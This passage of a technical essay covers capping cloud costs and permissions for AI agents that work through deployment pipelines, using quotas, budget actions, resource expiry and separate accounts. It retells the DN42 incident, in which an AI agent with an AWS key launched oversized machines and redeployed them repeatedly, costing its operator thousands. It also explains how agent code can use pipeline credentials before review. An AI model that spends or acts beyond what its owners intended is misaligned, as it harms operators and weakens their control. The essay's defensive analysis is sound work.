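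Gallo also proves that no system can combine three properties: permission checks that ignore what caused a request, deputies with rights of their own, and safety from confused deputies. An ordinary shared cloud role has the first two, so it can't be safe from confused deputies. Since a runner needs rights of its own, the realistic option is to make the permission check depend on what caused the request.

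These are proofs about a model, and Gallo leaves open how a system would produce the evidence that links one step to the next. The model doesn't yet cover chains that join, as when several commits end up in one apply. A deputy could also wrongly treat a requested action as its own. For instance, an autoscaler might treat adding machines for the agent's pending pods as its own routine maintenance.

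Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose giving an agent a small baseline of rights and letting it request more within limits set by its owner. The extra rights expire automatically, and holding them uses up a budget that refills over time. In their example, a right to read has weight 1, a right to write 3, and a right to administer 9. The agent can see how much of the budget its rights use and give back those it no longer needs.

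The scheme also forbids a session to combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for outside communication or changes. It multiplies the cost by 1.5 when a session has one of the three and by 3 when it has two, and it refuses any request that would add the third.

Parkinson and colleagues present this scheme as a concept and leave the question of whether it works to future research. Their definition of effective authority includes what an agent can cause through tools, but the scheme doesn't cover credentials and channels missing from the declared setup. If nobody declares the shop's pipeline, the agent pays for the right to write to one repository, at the same price whether the pipeline then starts ten machines or 200.

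The review by Surapani and colleagues lists runtime enforcement, which checks each action as it happens, among the main unsolved problems. It focuses on the moment when an agent calls a tool. For the agent in the container, that moment is the push, and a check at that point would show a permitted change to a branch. A runner may create the machines hours later through its own request.

AWS's forwarded sessions and agent tokens exist as products, but AWS's documentation doesn't report how well its mechanisms contain agents. The proposals by Gallo and by Parkinson and colleagues are arguments that nobody appears to have tested on a pipeline.

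### Cloud keys, a broad pipeline or a narrowed one

A team can give its agent cloud keys, access to a broad pipeline, or access to a narrowed pipeline. In the table, the broad pipeline gives its full role to tests and plans on every branch. The narrowed pipeline has the test group of ten machines, a read-only role for plans, and an apply role that only reviewed changes on the main branch can use.

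| | Agent holds cloud keys | Broad pipeline | Narrowed pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines the agent can start before a merge | As many as the keys and quotas allow | As many as the pipeline's role and quotas allow | Ten |
| After a merge | No merge needed | As many as the role and quotas allow | As many as reviewers, the apply role and quotas allow |
| Creator in the cloud's log | The agent, if it has its own role | The pipeline's role | The pipeline's role |
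| Record of the reason | None, unless the agent's session log survives | The commit | The commit and its review |
| Chance to stop the machines in advance | Only in the agent's own product | Before the run, if the team has a gate there | Before the merge or the apply |

The case for a pipeline is that the change is visible in a file, the repository records it, and the team can require a check before it takes effect. AWS recommends CloudFormation's service roles for much the same reason.

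The case for using a pipeline instead of giving the agent direct keys is weak when the pipeline has broad permissions. Tests and plans run before the merge review, so the review can come too late to stop the agent's code from running. While the job runs, that code can use the job's temporary credentials, which comes close to giving the agent keys. The cloud's log records only the pipeline's role. Direct keys are better for logging alone, because the log can then identify the agent, provided it has its own role.

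A broad pipeline can also let an agent do more harm than narrow keys would. AWS lets a program request temporary credentials with a session policy, which can only reduce the role's rights. An agent with read-only keys for an hour can't use them to start any machines, but an agent with no keys can start 200 through a broad pipeline. Taking away an agent's keys therefore improves safety only if the pipeline that replaces them can do less than the keys could, or if somebody checks the agent's requests in time.

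Many existing roles could probably work with fewer permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. A team could not safely remove all of the other 99%, because a runner may need some permissions only once a year, for example to restore a database.

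Roles also have to be kept narrow over time. When an apply fails because the role lacks a permission, the quickest fix is to add it, and few people remove it later. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, so a request for wider rights may get little scrutiny. AWS recommends reviewing agents' roles every quarter and removing permissions they no longer need. If an agent works through a pipeline, the review also has to cover the pipeline's roles.

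## Quotas, budgets and expiry dates in the cloud account

Even a narrowed apply role can usually create any number of the machines it covers. A quota limits that number, and the cloud provider enforces it on the account where the machines are created, no matter which deputy requested them.

Neither the agent's $20 session cap nor a limit on model spending covers those machines. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that tools for capping language model costs count calls to model providers but not cloud resources. Waxell's own budget policy also counts tokens and model costs, not the cloud bill.

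Kelly proposes a gateway that checks each of the agent's tool calls before it runs. In the shop's case, the gateway would check the push but not the runner's later requests. Kelly acknowledges that it governs only the calls that pass through it.

### How large the loss can get

A quota gives an upper limit on the loss:

L ≤ Q × T

L is the loss before the stop, Q is the hourly cost of everything the quota allows to exist at once, and T is the number of hours until somebody notices and shuts the resources down. For machines at $4 an hour, the limits are:

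| Quota | Stopped after 24 hours | Stopped after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 200 machines | $19,200 | $800 |
| 10 machines | $960 | $40 |

T is the less dependable factor because it depends on people. Jacobs's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* retells a Financial Times report that an Amazon project exceeded its budget by 860% and nobody noticed for five months. Another overrun, of $134,000, took more than two weeks to catch. The first involved charges for an AI model, and neither is described as an agent starting machines, but a forgotten group of machines can also go unnoticed. Over two weeks, 200 machines would cost $268,800 and ten $13,440.

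Q can also be larger than it looks, for several reasons:

- **Regions.** Most AWS quotas apply to one Region (a geographic group of data centres), according to AWS. A quota of ten machines in each of 15 Regions allows 150 machines, or $14,400 in 24 hours. An organisation-wide denial of Regions that the team doesn't use brings the figure back down.
- **Units.** For ordinary machines, AWS's quota counts vCPUs. The shop's workers have 96 each, so ten of them need a quota of 960, which would also allow 240 machines with four vCPUs.
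- **Accounts.** If 20 agent tasks each have an account with a quota of ten machines, they can run 200 between them.
- **Other charges.** A quota on machines doesn't limit databases, data transfer or paid AI models.

Paid API calls can be the fastest way to spend money. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes an accounting agent that got stuck on a corrupted record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. Churchill attributes the case to a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A quota of ten machines would not have slowed the agent, because it does not limit API calls.

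### Who can raise a quota

A quota is a hard limit until someone raises it. AWS support may approve, deny or partly approve a request for an increase, and AWS says an increase can take a couple of days to take effect. The increase itself is free, so a team has little reason to keep its quotas close to what it uses.

A pipeline can also request a larger quota, since the request is an ordinary command. Its role needs the necessary permission, without which callers get an "access denied" error (AWS, 2019). In an example from AWS, the resulting record shows the identity that made the call, which for a pipeline will be only the role. Terraform's AWS provider has a resource type for quota requests, so one pull request could include both 200 machines and a request for the quota to run them.

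To prevent this, an administrator can deny the permission `servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease` to every role that an agent can reach through a deputy.

AWS can also request quota increases automatically. In November 2025, it announced that its optional automatic quota management could adjust quotas according to a customer's usage (AWS, 2025). *Service Quotas Automatic Management* describes notifications at 80% and 95% of a quota, and a "Notify and Auto-Adjust" mode that also requests an increase. According to *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, the system submits these requests without a support case, though AWS doesn't approve all of them.

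Automatic quota adjustment is convenient for a growing web shop, but in an account where agents work, it could let a runaway job raise its own limit, because heavy use triggers the request for an increase. A team that relies on a quota to contain agents should use the notifications and leave automatic adjustment off.

### Budgets act on old data

A budget in AWS is a spending threshold that triggers a notification or an action. It doesn't stop spending at the threshold. AWS updates budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the threshold before the notification arrives. AWS promises only that it will update the underlying billing data at least once a day.

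Suppose the shop has a monthly budget of $1,000 and the 200 machines start just after a billing update. They use up the budget in 75 minutes. If the next update comes 8 to 12 hours later and already includes their cost, the team hears about it after spending $6,400 to $9,600. If the billing data lags by a full day, the team hears after spending $19,200.

AWS documents two other gaps in the alerts. Alerts based on forecasts need about five weeks of usage data, so a new account for agents won't get them at first. An alert based on actual spending goes out only once per budget period for each threshold. If ordinary spending sets off the 80% alert on the 20th of the month, it won't go out again when an agent starts 200 machines on the 21st, so it helps to add alerts at higher thresholds.

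Budget actions go further than alerts. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* explains that they can run automatically or wait for a person's approval. They can attach a policy that forbids new resources, or they can target specific machines and databases. Each kind has a weakness in the shop's case:

- A policy that forbids new machines doesn't stop the 200 that are already running, which continue to cost $800 an hour.
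- An action that targets specific machines has to name them, and nobody could have listed the agent's machines before they existed.
- If the machines belong to an autoscaling group, AWS restarts or replaces them after the action stops them. The team needs a second action that removes the permissions the group uses to launch machines.

The organisation's management account can use a budget action to apply an organisation-wide denial to the agent's account, but that action can't stop machines there. To stop them, the team needs another budget inside the agent's account that the pipeline's role can't change.

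Tags can get around the second weakness. AWS News' *Introducing Budget Controls for AWS* (2025) describes an open-source tool that reads a tag on each resource with the value "Inform", "Stop" or "Terminate". It sends an alert at 80% of the budget and carries out the tagged action at 90%. New machines are covered if they carry the tag, so the runner should add it rather than rely on the agent's file to do so. The tool still can't act until AWS Budgets registers the spending.

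An alert on machine launches is much faster than one on spending. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* notes that CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls, records a request for machines within minutes, while its cost appears in the billing data about a day later. The alert should count machines rather than requests, because one request can start many machines. It also needs a threshold above normal use, since people will soon ignore an alert that fires on every test run of ten machines.

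The table sets these controls side by side, from the fastest to the slowest.

| Control on AWS | When it acts | Effect on new machines | Effect on the 200 already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service quota | At the request | Refuses those above the limit | None |
| Denial of a machine type | At the request | Refuses that type | None |
| Alert on launches | Within minutes | None until somebody responds | None until somebody responds |
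| Budget alert | Hours to a day later | None until somebody responds | None until somebody responds |
| Budget action, denial | Hours to a day later | Refuses them | None |
| Budget action, stop | Hours to a day later | None | Stops those it names, unless autoscaling replaces them |

Google Cloud and Azure both refuse requests that exceed a quota, which for machines is usually a number of processors per region. An ordinary budget on either platform only sends notifications, unless the team connects it to an automation that shuts things down. Cost data arrives late on both. Azure has a spending limit that stops usage for some subscriptions that come with free credit, but not for ordinary pay-as-you-go ones.

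### The DN42 incident

The best-documented case of an agent running up a cloud bill is from May 2026. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes it from the perspective of the people the agent was bothering. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise the routing techniques used on the internet. On May 9, an account named JertLinc3522 introduced itself there as a "friendly AI agent" and asked the administrators to register it so it could build an index of the network.

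The agent explained that its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories. It also said its user had given it an AWS API key that would expire the following week. The user had thus restricted its work in git repositories but let it use AWS, which costs more.

According to InfoQ, the agent decided that the scan needed five machines with 48 vCPUs each, plus load balancers and Lambda functions. People who followed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The operator noticed the charges on a credit card and stopped the agent after about a day. The operator reported a bill of $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

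That bill was too large to come from the five machines alone. At the $0.05 per vCPU-hour used earlier for the forecasting jobs, they would cost $12 an hour, or $288 a day, and the bill was about 23 times as much. According to the operator, whose explanation Kelly relays from Lan Tian's account, the agent repeatedly deployed the same CloudFormation template, and each deployment added another set of machines, load balancers and functions.

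That is plausible. About 23 copies running for a full day would account for the total in machine charges alone, and fewer would be enough if the other resources are included. Outgoing data, which AWS charges for separately, may have added to it. But nobody appears to have published an itemised bill, so each resource's share is unknown. Kelly cautions that the figures are the operator's own, and that the public record doesn't show whether the operator had set up any budget alerts. Without that information, the incident isn't evidence that an alert failed.

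The agent had its own AWS credentials, so this was not a confused deputy problem. A narrower key would have prevented the loss. The case does show how quickly an agent can spend money by repeating a step it thinks has failed. The key's expiry date didn't help, because the damage took a day and the key had about a week left. If the agent had been confined to one Region, a quota of 240 vCPUs there would have allowed the first five machines and blocked those in every later copy.

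A pipeline could produce the same pattern for an agent without a key. Suppose the shop's test script gives each environment a new name, and the step that deletes old environments is broken. If the agent pushes 23 times while looking for a bug, it leaves 230 machines running at a total of $920 an hour.

### A separate account with a small quota

A quota has only one value per account in each Region, so production and agents in the same account share it. If the shop's quota allows 200 machines and production uses 120, an agent's tests can take the other 80. The tests can cost $320 an hour, and production can't grow until they stop.

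A separate account for each agent or task, which InfoQ also recommends, avoids this. Using a new account is also the simplest way to get a low quota, because AWS's quota request command is for increases. AWS may even give new accounts less than its default quota.

The separate account also makes automatic shutdowns safer, because a budget action that shuts down everything in the agent's account may ruin an experiment but won't take the shop offline.

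### Expiry of the resources themselves

Expiry doesn't depend on billing data or on anyone noticing. Like the expiry of schedules, it sets an end date in advance, but here it applies to the machines a run has created. A team can set it up as follows:

1. The runner tags everything it creates for an agent with an owner, a task and an expiry time.
2. A policy check blocks any plan in which a temporary resource has no expiry time, or one beyond the team's maximum.
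3. A clean-up program that the agent can't edit looks for expired resources every few minutes and deletes them.
4. The program tells the owner what it deleted and what it failed to delete.

Suppose the shop's tests leave ten machines running at 6 p.m. on a Friday because the script that deletes them crashed. By 9 a.m. on Monday, the machines have cost $2,520. If they had been set to expire after three hours, they would have cost $120.

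Expiry limits the cost of each machine, but an agent that keeps pushing commits can replace expired machines with new ones. With a quota of ten machines, it can still spend $960 a day.

Vendors offer parts of this. HashiCorp's *Lower your AWS cloud costs with Terraform and Lambda* presents a chat tool for dealing with machines developers have lost track of. HCP Terraform can also delete everything in a workspace on a set date or after a period without activity. Deleting a whole environment is usually better than deleting single machines, which an autoscaling group or the next Terraform apply would recreate. It also removes the disks and load balancers, which would otherwise keep costing money.

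The clean-up program is also a deputy, because it uses its own permissions to delete resources based on their expiry tags. If its role covers production, an agent could get the order database deleted by setting the database's expiry tag to yesterday's date in a Terraform file. The plan would show "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy", but the program would delete the database a few minutes after the apply. Its role should therefore cover only the accounts for temporary work.

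Even there, deletion can destroy results that somebody wanted. Stopping a machine instead ends the charge for computing but keeps the disk, which costs much less. The program can delete the disk a week later if nobody has claimed it.

### When a limit is too tight

Low limits can also disrupt workloads. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* warns that a workload that outgrows its quotas can become unstable, and advises teams to consider requesting increases automatically. Wittig's *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?* (2026) also mentions downtime as a possible result of reaching a quota. AWS's advice is the opposite of the advice for an agent's account, but each is right for the accounts it concerns.

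If the shop's production quota were ten machines and a sale brought in enough customers to need 40, AWS would refuse to start the other 30. A quota increase that takes two days would arrive after the sale. The shop could also run short of machines if a Region failed and the team tried to move to another where it had kept the quota low or banned new machines. Some deployments also start the new machines before stopping the old ones, so they briefly need twice the usual number.

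Automatic stops can also trigger by mistake. In July 2026 a fault in AWS's cost estimates showed customers hugely inflated bills. TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026) mentions a customer who normally paid a cent or two a month and received an alert for $1.5 billion. AWS paused the estimates while it repaired them. A budget action based on such a figure could have blocked a business with normal spending from adding machines, and during the pause a real overrun could have gone unreported. In production, budget actions are safer if they wait for a person's approval.

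A production quota has to cover the busiest day and a failed Region, so it will often be too high to stop an agent's mistake once it is merged. If the shop needs a quota of 200 machines, the team can't reduce Q and has to shorten T instead. An alert on launches, sent to someone on call who has permission to shut machines down, could limit the loss to about $800.
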